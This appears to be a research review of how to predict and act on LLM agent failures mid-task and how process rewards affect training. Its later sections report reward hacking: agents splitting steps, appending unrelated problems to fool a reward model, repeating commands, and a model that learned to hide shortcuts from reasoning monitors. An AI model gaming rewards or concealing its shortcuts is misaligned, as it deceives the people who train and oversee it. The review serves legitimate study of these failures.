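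Raghu and colleagues asked a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model for its confidence throughout 201 τ²-bench runs, and most of its answers were close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Rescaling these answers using known outcomes changed the AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, by 5.67. The size of that improvement depends on how the calculation limits extreme forecasts, because a forecast of exactly 1.00 on a failed run would otherwise receive an infinite penalty. Before rescaling, the model scored far worse than a constant forecast of the average success rate. Afterwards it scored only 0.008 better, so even with the overconfidence corrected, its answers contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

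Scoring a monitor becomes harder once it starts stopping runs, because a stopped run has no outcome. Raghu and colleagues show how to score runs that end for an unrelated reason, such as a fixed limit on steps. Their method does not cover runs that a monitor stopped because they looked likely to fail. The operator can check such a monitor by letting a random sample of the flagged runs finish.

### Forecasts for a new agent

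A predictor's probabilities may be right for one group of agents but wrong for the next. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examined this on 4,989 SWE-bench Verified runs by ten models, using a predictor modelled on EarlyEval but without the reference-solution features. For each model, Cao trained the predictor on the other nine models' runs and applied it to that model's runs, with both thresholds at 0.95.

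Overall, the predictions of success were nearly calibrated. Their average stated probability was 0.97, and 95% of them were right. The predictions of failure had an average stated probability of 0.96, but only 85% were right. Nearly half of the 52 wrong predictions of failure were about runs by one model, Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded in every run in the test data. Excluding that model's runs, 92% of the predictions of failure were right.

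Some of the errors behind these averages are large. For GPT-5-mini, the predictor stopped 235 runs as successes with an average stated probability of 0.97, but only 78% had succeeded and the other 51 had failed. Recording those 51 as successes would raise GPT-5-mini's measured success rate on the 500 tasks by about ten percentage points, before accounting for successes wrongly recorded as failures. Shi and colleagues report an average change of only 1.1 points for their own version of the predictor on this benchmark. For Claude Opus 4.6, the predictions of failure were too confident by 11 points, although this figure is based on only 41 runs.

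One cause is that agents succeed at different rates, so a predictor trained on stronger agents expects too many successes from a weaker one. When Cao corrected for this using each agent's true success rate, which a user would not know in advance, the error for GPT-5-mini fell from 19 to 14 points, so the success rate explains only part of it. Both errors also persisted when Cao left out various other models from the training data, split the tasks in half and varied the threshold.

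Such errors were the exception. When Cao applied the same predictor to pairs of unseen agents, their calibration errors typically differed by 2 points for predictions of success and 4 points for predictions of failure. Nor does the evidence show that these two models are hard to predict in general. On TerminalBench, the predictor never became confident enough to declare a success for GPT-5-mini, and its error for Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet Cao's criterion for a persistent one. But a user with a new agent cannot tell in advance whether the predictor will make large errors on it, and would need finished runs by that agent, with known outcomes, to find out how reliable a forecast of 0.95 is.

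## Does acting on a mid-task judgement help?

An operator who expects a run to fail can interrupt the agent and then let it continue, abandon the run, or restart it. Each of these can also ruin a run that would have succeeded.

### Interrupting the agent

Vasudev and colleagues tested two kinds of interruption. When their critic estimated the chance of failure at above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let it try again (rollback) or kept the action and added a message warning that it might lead to failure. The critic could interrupt up to three times per run. Three models attempted questions from HotPotQA and GAIA, as well as household chores in ALFWorld.

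Each type of interruption had one version that used the critic's raw probabilities and one that used rescaled probabilities, making four versions in total. The table compares the success rates (%) of the undisturbed agent and the best version.

| Benchmark | Agent | Undisturbed | Best version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
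| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | −26.0 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | +0.5 |

Interruptions helped only in ALFWorld, where these agents nearly always fail, even though picking the best of four versions biases the results in favor of interrupting. The losses occurred despite the critic's AUROC of 0.94.

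A short calculation explains why the failure rate matters. Suppose an agent attempts N tasks, first undisturbed and then with interruptions. Undisturbed, it fails on pN of them. The interruptions turn a share r of these failures into successes (the recovery rate) and a share d of the (1 − p)N successes into failures (the disruption rate). The success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

This is positive when p·r > d − p·d. Adding p·d to both sides gives p(r + d) > d, so interrupting helps only if

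p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B had p = 0.89, r = 0.12 and d = 0.56. The threshold is 0.56/0.68 = 0.82, and the change is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = +0.045, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. If the agent failed on only 40% of tasks and the other rates stayed the same, the change would be 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.56 = −0.288, a loss of almost 29 points.

The second result is an illustration, not a forecast, because r and d would probably change too. Even without interruptions, an agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. This chance variation adds to both rates, and its effects on the overall change cancel out on average. But an agent that rarely succeeds will often fail to repeat a success, which makes d look high.

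Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deployment, with and without interruptions, and enabling interruptions only if p is clearly above the threshold. Their pilot correctly predicted that rollback would help in ALFWorld, but the gain was smaller on all 202 tasks (at most 2.1 points) than in the pilot (4.7 points). The pilot's rates were estimated from 150 runs, but only 16 of those succeeded undisturbed, which leaves about 16 runs for estimating d. If an agent rarely fails, there would instead be few runs for estimating r. Vasudev and colleagues did not test whether a pilot on one kind of task predicts results on another.

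On HotPotQA, every disrupted run was one where the undisturbed agent had the right answer within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted. Qwen then started searching, the critic interrupted the search too, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

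A perfect critic would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, so d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this ceiling for rollback on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points for the same models. The actual critic was hardly better than chance at choosing when to interrupt. Qwen succeeded on 51% of HotPotQA tasks with the critic, 49% when interrupted equally often at random steps, and 57% without interruptions. Part of the critic's AUROC may come from recognising hard tasks, since the AUROC is calculated on steps pooled from 21 test tasks.

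These results are evidence only against crude interruptions by a small critic, which had 0.6 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter version predicted failure no better, but both were trained on the same small collection of runs. With 30 tasks, the GAIA test could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more. MiniMax's collapse is well above that threshold, but the smaller losses on GAIA are not.

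### Advice the agent can use

The warning in that study indicated that something might be wrong but included no advice on what to do instead. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, review a system that also gave agents information on how to recover from workflow faults. The system raised the completion rate from 10.9% to 28.1%. Moving the same number of warnings to other points in the run made no detectable difference, so Zhang and Chang attribute the gain to the recovery information rather than the timing.

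In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to give useful advice. They paused an agent at a random step, had the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue once with each. Reinforcement learning then made the critic more likely to write the kind of advice that led to success. After training, the agent decided when to consult the critic, up to three times per run. The table gives success rates in percent. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require several facts, here with 20 passages to search.

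| Agent and task | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.8 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

Kimi K3 is far larger than the trained critic, but when used as a critic without training, it made both strong agents worse. All the critics gave advice when the agent asked for it, so letting the agent choose when to ask does not explain the trained critic's advantage. The trained critic might have helped only because it had learned the task and the agent had not. To test this, Polezhaev and colleagues first trained the agent on MuSiQue until it stopped improving. Adding a critic still raised the agent's success rate from 49.7% to 63.6%.

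The benefit varied by setting. When agents had to search Wikipedia, a trained critic raised success rates by only 0.8 to 6.2 points for three models it had not trained with. Training the critic also requires restoring the environment to the same state for every continuation, which is impractical for many real tasks.

Strong coding agents may not benefit from advice either. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 send corrective feedback to agents while they worked on bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate rose from 48.2% to 52.4%, but the stronger Qwen3.6-27B's fell from 66.6% to 63.4%. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

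*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) examines bugs that an agent fixed without advice but failed to fix with it. In nearly all these cases, the advice was correct and timely but the agent failed to follow it. In one run, the monitor requested advice at step 14 because the agent had spent a long time reading code without writing a patch. Without advice, the agent kept reading until step 24 and then fixed the bug.

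### Abandoning the run

Abandoning a run saves the resources it would still have used but gives up any chance of success. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the user limit the loss of successful runs in advance. The system reads the agent's internal activations after each of the first six rounds of interaction. A simple classifier, called a probe, converts them into a failure score, and a gate stops the run if the score is above a threshold.

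The user chooses what share of the runs that would have succeeded must survive all six gates, for example 90%. The losses at separate gates do not combine in a fixed way. If two gates each let 98% of successful runs through, 98% survive both when the gates stop the same runs, but only 96% survive when they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore search for a good combination:

1. They consider six survival rates for each gate, from 85% to 100%, where 100% switches the gate off.
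2. For each rate, they use finished runs to find a threshold that lets at least that share of successful runs through, with 95% confidence.
3. They simulate all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations on a second set of tasks.
4. They discard any combination whose overall survival rate is less than two points above the user's target, and keep the one that saves the most tokens. If none remains, the system never stops a run.

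The search divides the permitted losses between rounds. Stopping earlier saves more tokens, but early scores may be unreliable. For Qwen3-1.7B in the online shop WebShop, the probe's AUROC was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third, so the permitted losses are better used in later rounds. The table shows the percentage of generated tokens saved on WebShop and TextCraft, a crafting game.

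| Task | Agent | Best single gate, 90% survive | Six gates, 90% survive | Six gates, 95% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

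The average survival rate on new tasks was never more than 2.4 percentage points from its target. But a 90% target still means losing about a tenth of successes, so a 50% success rate would fall to about 45%. Ruan and colleagues did not measure savings in time or money.

A user who needs a formal guarantee can test the chosen gates on fresh runs. If the gates stop none of n successful runs, the user can be 95% confident that the true survival rate is at least 0.05^(1/n). A guarantee of 95% survival takes at least 59 successful runs, and one of 99% takes 299. The guarantee applies only to tasks like those in the test. The system also stops runs less readily when successes are scarce. In ALFWorld, where Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, it saved only 2.4% of tokens at the 95% target.

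Like other failure predictors, the probes may mainly detect which tasks are hard, even though Ruan and colleagues tested them on tasks not used in training. For Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft, the AUROC was already 0.86 after one round, when the agent had done very little. The study does not report AUROC within tasks, although its TextCraft data contain eight attempts at each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that similar probes performed close to chance within tasks.

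If so, the savings come from giving up on those tasks. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continue or Restart?* that filtering them out before the run would also save the first rounds. In the simulations described earlier, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of at least about 0.84 to improve on a good choice of tasks.

### Starting again

Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether starting a new attempt is a better use of tokens than finishing the current one, using 147,002 recorded coding runs from four combinations of model and harness. Their policy stopped low-scoring runs after 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task. Both attempts had to fit within one budget, so a budget of 75,000 tokens left 55,000 for the replacement.

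Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than restarting in 216 of 224 comparisons. Seven were ties, and in the last one restarting added less than 0.01 percentage points. With Qwen3.5 in the SWE-agent harness and a budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the lower-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7%. The replacement had to explore the code again with less budget, and the monitors' scores did not identify which attempts needed replacing (within-task AUROC was about 0.50).

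Restarting runs by score beat restarting the same number at random by up to 2.0 points. Srinivasan and colleagues attributed 1.75 points of this difference to choosing which tasks to restart and 0.24 to choosing between attempts at the same task. The policy mostly stopped attempts at hard tasks, where there were few successes to lose.

Wang and colleagues' system, FailFast–RestartSmart, keeps some of the first attempt's work. Its monitor, FailFast, is a 0.6-billion-parameter model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. It raises no alarm during the first 20 of the 100 permitted steps because its scores are too noisy then. Early alarms would also leave little work to save. In the main collection that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, only a third of the agents had edited any code within their first 20,000 tokens. After step 20, FailFast raises an alarm only after several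 scores exceed the threshold, so one odd step can't end a run.

The monitor can learn more from intermediate test results than from the final outcome. Suppose a bug fix must make four failing tests pass. If labels depend only on the final outcome, a run that has fixed three of them gets the same label as a run that has fixed none when both eventually fail. During training, Wang and colleagues replay the agent's commands, run the tests on each intermediate patch, and train the monitor to predict what share of the originally failing tests now pass. The live monitor has no access to these tests. In an experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, this training raised the share of failing runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7% when the monitor was allowed to stop up to 5% of successful runs. It made no consistent difference when the limit was 25%.

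When used only to stop runs, FailFast saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents at the 5% limit. A rule based only on step count saved 10.0% to 12.0%. With Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast saved 20.4%, but the runs it wrongly stopped would have added 3.2 points to the success rate.

RestartSmart starts a new attempt with the same model and a fresh budget. The new agent does not see the old conversation, because Wang and colleagues found that summaries of it led the agent back into the same faulty reasoning. It can inspect, apply or ignore the old code changes, and is told that they may be wrong. The system waits for the old agent to finish its current edits before saving them. This wait reduced the share of wrongly interrupted successes that Qwen3.6-27B failed to repeat from 18.8% to 8.8%.

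Restarting with the edits kept worked better than restarting from scratch (a cold restart) when both followed the same alarms. In 500 runs by Qwen3.6-27B with the limit set at 25%, the monitor stopped 114 runs that would have failed and 80 that would have succeeded. Restarting with the edits rescued 33 of the failures and lost 7 of the successes, a net gain of 26. A cold restart rescued 23 and lost 22, a net gain of one.

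The formula for interruptions also applies to restarts. The next table gives r and d, calculated over all runs, including those where the monitor did not intervene. The HotPotQA row comes from one pass through 100 tasks.

| Response | p | r | d | Threshold for p | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback, Qwen-3-8B, HotPotQA | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.53 | −4.0 points |
| Cold restart, Qwen3.6-27B, coding | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.32 | +0.2 points |
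| Restart with edits, Qwen3.6-27B, coding | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | +5.2 points |

Keeping the edits made restarting safe enough to help an agent that already succeeded two thirds of the time. Restarting this way raised total token use by 43.8% compared with running each task once, while cold restarts raised it by 18.2%. For the other two agents, restarting with the edits added 3.0 to 4.0 points, but its advantage over a cold restart was not statistically significant for either agent alone.

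The experiment shows that the old edits were useful to Qwen3.6-27B, but it does not show that FailFast recognises failing attempts. A version of the monitor that did not see the agent's recent steps still caught 22.8% of the agent's failures at the 5% limit, compared with 30.5% for the full version, so much of the signal may come from the task. When Srinivasan and colleagues adapted the monitor to work without the intermediate test results, its within-task AUROC at 20,000 tokens was 0.50, which is chance level. However, they tested different agents and only at one early point, so later alarms from the original monitor could be more informative.

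### Choosing a response

Whether to stop a run depends partly on the cost of finishing it, but not on the money already spent. Suppose a completed task is worth $20, and the current run needs another $3 of computing and has a 0.10 chance of success. Continuing is worth 0.10 × $20 − $3 = −$1, so it is better to stop. If a new attempt costs $5 and has a 0.40 chance of success, it is worth $3, so the user should restart. But if the task is hard and a new attempt has only a 0.15 chance, it is worth −$2, and the user should give up. A monitor that detects only hard tasks can therefore justify abandoning a run but not restarting it. If the current run needed only another $0.50, finishing it would be worth $1.50 even with a 0.10 chance of success. When complete attempts are cheap, finishing the run before retrying can work better than stopping early, as it did for the research agents in *Last Step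 Matters*.

How often an agent fails determines how many good runs an alarm puts at risk. Consider a monitor that catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If 90 of 100 runs would fail, it flags 54 failures and one success. If only 10 would fail, it flags 6 failures and 9 successes. So if an agent usually succeeds, the response to an alarm has to do little damage to a good run, such as a restart that keeps the agent's edits.

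Rollback and restarting also depend on whether actions can be undone. Zhang and Chang describe a simulation in which a safety system stopped faults from spreading in 99.5% of cases with or without rollback, but removing rollback cut task success from 83.3% to 2.6%. They consider reversibility a plausible reason why acting on a warning works better in some settings than in others, but the studies they compare did not vary reversibility separately from the model, the task and the type of response. If an action can't be undone, such as a payment, the judgement has to come before the agent acts. A false alarm then only takes up the time a person needs to check the payment.

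## What happens when agents are trained on progress scores?

A poor judgement about one run can waste computing time or spoil a good attempt, but training on poor judgements changes how the agent behaves in every later run. If a judge rewards something that merely tends to accompany progress, such as checking one's work, the agent can learn to do more of it without getting further with the task.

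### How a process reward enters training

A process reward is a reward for individual steps, which researchers usually add to the outcome score. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, do this with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method in which the agent attempts each task several times. The outcome term compares each attempt with the others:

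A_i^out = (o_i − μ_o) / σ_o.

Here o_i is the final score of attempt i, and μ_o and σ_o are the mean and standard deviation of the group's final scores. Training makes everything the agent wrote in that attempt more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. A useless turn in a successful attempt therefore gets as much credit as the turn that solved the problem.

The process term makes the same comparison for one turn at a time. A turn is one response by the model, which may contain several tool calls. If a judge gives turn t of attempt i the score r_{i,t}, the total is

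A_{i,t} = A_i^out + λ (r_{i,t} − μ_t) / σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for turn t across the attempts, and λ is the weight of the process reward. The table shows an invented group of four attempts, with λ = 0.5.

| Attempt | Final score | Outcome term | Judge's score for turn 5 | Weighted process term | Total for turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +1.22 | −1 | −0.61 | +0.61 |
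| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | +1 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

Attempts 2 and 3 both have an average final score, so the agent would learn nothing from them if the outcome were the only reward. The process reward makes the useful turn in attempt 2 more likely. It also halves the credit for the harmful turn in attempt 1, but that turn still becomes more likely because the attempt went well overall.

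Comparing the same turn across attempts is crude, because the agent may be looking for a file in turn 5 of one attempt and testing a repair in turn 5 of another. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) object to comparing steps that serve unrelated purposes, so in *Lean4AgenticRL* they compare steps from the same stage of the work.

### Training a video editor

In an experiment published in October 2026, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers. There were four types of task:

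- Content Selection: choose which of the candidate shots to use.
- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends so that the sequence has a given length.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions to a finished picture sequence, then render the video.

A program scores the first two types by comparing the agent's answer with the trailer the studio released. Rough Cut combines a program's score with ratings by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut uses only that model's ratings. All scores run from 0 to 1, but scores on different types of task are not comparable.

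A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, supplied the process reward. It read the run in blocks of ten turns and rated each turn three times, and the turn's score was the average rating. It gave +1 to turns that produced new relevant information, made a verified correction or clearly advanced the edit, 0 to routine file operations, and −1 to errors or false claims of having checked something.

The researchers trained one copy of the model on the outcome alone and two copies with the process reward added. One of these kept λ at 0.5 throughout the 50 updates. The other kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates and then reduced it according to

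λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³,

where u is the number of the update. This gives 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and zero from update 30 onwards. The last 20 updates therefore used only the outcome.

Each trained model attempted each of 81 tasks four times. The tasks came from six films that were not in the training data. The table shows the average scores.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
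|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decaying process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

The fixed process reward did worse than outcome-only training on everything except Fine Cut. On Content Selection, it left the model worse than it had been before training, and an agent that selected every shot would have done about as well (0.478). The decaying reward gave the best overall score, but nearly nine tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. It did slightly worse than outcome-only training on two of the other three types.

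### Why the reward rose while the work got worse

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training, but the outcome score fell after update 30. The models' behaviour on the test tasks suggests why.

| Training | Turns per run | Tool calls per run | Images viewed per run | Characters of reasoning per turn | Runs that hit a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 644 | 1.5% |
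| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 618 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 761 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process reward | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 1,035 | 6.2% |

The agent trained with the fixed reward made more than three times as many tool calls as the one trained on the outcome alone. It kept collecting evidence and often reached the 100-turn limit, or another limit, before committing to a result. A run that ends without the required file scores zero.

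Zhao and colleagues blame the unfinished runs on both redundant tool calls and excessive reasoning, but their figures point more to the tool calls. Multiplying turns by reasoning per turn gives roughly 63,000 characters of reasoning per run for the fixed reward, 59,000 for the decaying reward and 28,000 for outcome-only training. The decaying-reward agent, which was the most successful, reasoned almost as much as the fixed-reward agent, which often failed to finish, but it made 40% fewer tool calls.

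The judge counted a repeated action as an error only if the agent ran exactly the same command three turns in a row with the same output, and there was also evidence that the repetition was redundant. An agent could therefore run redundant checks without penalty by varying them slightly.

The formula may also have discouraged the agent from finishing. Suppose that at turn 30 the agent submits its result in one attempt, which scores 0 as a routine operation, and inspects more footage in the others, which scores +1. The process term then penalizes submitting but not continuing, because at turn 31 it compares only the attempts that are still running. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the large number of unfinished runs.

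The agent kept some of the habits that the process reward had encouraged, even after the reward's weight was reduced to zero. It still looked at many more images than the agent trained only on the outcome, and it usually finished. However, the researchers chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the results with the fixed reward. The process reward was still rising, so they needed the outcome scores to see the problem. This makes the method harder to use for tasks without a reliable outcome score.

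### Why the longest tasks still gained

Fine Cut was the longest type of task, taking the untrained model 87 turns on average, compared with 15 to 22 for the other types. Outcome-only training should work worst on long runs, because it gives a single score to dozens of different decisions.

The problem is worse when a run contains both good and bad turns. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash label every turn in one set of the untrained model's test runs, and then calculated a mixing score:

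2 × min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋).

Here n₊ is the number of good turns in a run and n₋ is the number of bad ones. A run with ten good turns and no bad ones scores 0, one with ten good and five bad scores 0.67, and one with equal numbers of each scores 1. The average score was 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other types. In Fine Cut, 17% of turns were good and 36% were bad. In the other types, 43% to 55% were good and 9% to 12% were bad, so giving every turn in a successful run the same credit did less harm.

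Zhao and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Another is that the fixed reward had less room to lengthen Fine Cut runs, which were already close to the limit before training and ended at an average of 85 turns. The reward raised the average for the other three types from 15–22 turns to 70–85.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Fine Cut is the only type without any score from a program, and the model that rated the results belongs to the same family as the one that supplied the process reward. If the two models tend to rate the same features highly, the agent could have learned to produce those features without editing better. The researchers also trained each version only once, so another training run might give a different result.

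### Other ways to earn the reward

In the trailer experiment, the agent overdid something that was useful in moderation. In other cases, agents have changed how they present their work or repeated actions that achieve nothing.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A 14-billion-parameter reward model checked each step of a solution and then gave a verdict on the answer. One version of the reward was

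0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a solution has three correct steps and one wrong step that spoils the answer. It earns 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30. If the model spreads the same correct work over 18 steps, the reward rises to 0.4 × 18/19 = 0.38, although the answer is still wrong. The trained model learned to split its steps in this way. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps for the same problem later, breaking simple additions into several calculations.

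Another version of the reward had the opposite effect. Each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps, so each step of a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single step earned 1. The model began to put its whole solution into one step. The reward model usually approved the first part of that step, which was enough to keep the reward positive.

A reward based only on the verdict, not the steps, could fail too. Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format of the answers, the model learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated problem it could solve. The reward model gave full marks based on the added problem, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

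Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk for coding agents. Their system divides a task into stages and rewards the agent for each stage that meets certain conditions by its end. A program checks some conditions, and a language model judges the rest. One condition might require the agent to keep fixing the code and retrying the test. An agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without changing anything, because the condition describes an activity rather than its result.

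That example is an illustration, but Wang and colleagues also measured the behaviour. They normally penalise repeated and empty commands. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter agent without this penalty, it issued 66.8% more repeated commands than before training. It also printed text for no purpose and ran placeholder commands. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified still rose from 44.0% to 49.4%, but this was only about half the gain of an agent trained with the penalty, which reached 56.0%.

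Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that web agents may fill in a form's fields repeatedly without ever submitting it. This can happen when each filled field earns a reward whether or not the agent completes the task. Suppose each entry earns 0.1, a successful submission earns 1, and 30% of the agent's submissions succeed. Submitting then earns 0.3 on average, while four more entries earn 0.4. If submitting ends the run, the agent earns more by continuing to fill in fields.

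Verma uses the form example to illustrate a design lesson and reports no experiment on it. He observed a related failure in a search agent whose reward was a weighted sum of terms for correct answers, evidence from the sources, low cost and little repetition. The agent improved on the last three while giving fewer correct answers, because those terms were easier to raise. Later designs try to remove this incentive by making the smaller rewards depend on success.

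### DeepSeek's objection and what followed

Developers knew about these risks before most of the experiments described here. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its report on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that it trained mainly with rewards for correct final answers. The report lists process reward models among the approaches that did not work and gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
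2. It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps.
3. A model that scores steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. But it concluded that in large-scale reinforcement learning, their benefits did not justify the extra computation.

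The first objection is weaker for agents, because each reply from the environment marks the end of a step. A mathematics model's own output determines where each step ends, so Rahman and colleagues' model could split and merge its steps. An agent can still take unnecessary turns, as the video editor did.

Rahman and colleagues made progress on the second objection. Without using an answer key, they had a model check every solution 16 times, took a majority vote to label each step, and trained the reward model on those labels. The labels agreed with human judgements on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% when the model checked each solution once. A mathematics model trained with this reward model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, while one trained with the correct answers averaged 43.9%.

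This is good evidence that a reward model can replace an answer key in mathematics, but weaker evidence for rewarding steps. The version that reached 47.4% used only the reward model's final verdict. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, Rahman and colleagues also used the step labels, so that wrong steps in correct solutions were not rewarded and correct steps in wrong solutions were not penalized. This raised average accuracy from 41.1% to 44.0%. Averaging the step scores into the reward gave the worst result of the four methods they compared.

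Reward hacking remains a problem. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, cites it as the reason for rewarding verifiable milestones.

Wang and colleagues got better results with process rewards than without them, partly by limiting when the rewards apply. Their system uses the process reward only if all of the agent's attempts at a task fail or at least three quarters succeed. When every attempt fails, the outcome term is zero for all of them, so the agent can learn from the task only if something else distinguishes the attempts. In a short comparison on coding tasks, an agent trained only on outcomes improved for about 15 updates, then fell back to roughly its original level by the 20th. The agent with process rewards improved through all 30. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the other agent's collapse, and more stable outcome-only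 training might have narrowed the gap.

Separate process rewards may also be unnecessary on theoretical grounds. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sullivan and Koller that, under mild assumptions, GRPO already contains an implicit process reward. Like Choudhury's step labels, this implicit reward depends on attempts that share their opening steps, so it is less informative when attempts at a long task have little in common. Wang and colleagues write that large-scale agent training still relies mainly on outcomes, and they include the 2026 models DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 as examples.

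### Penalising what the agent writes

Many judges read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions, which gives the agent another way to influence its score. *Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) found that judges pass more failed runs when the reasoning is altered and the actions stay the same. Training can produce a similar mismatch between reasoning and actions if the reward depends on what the reasoning says.

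Google reported an accidental example in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

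During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour was getting worse.

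A comparable run suggests that the penalty caused the change. When the system that assigned the reward could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

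## Can progress be rewarded without inviting agents to game the score?

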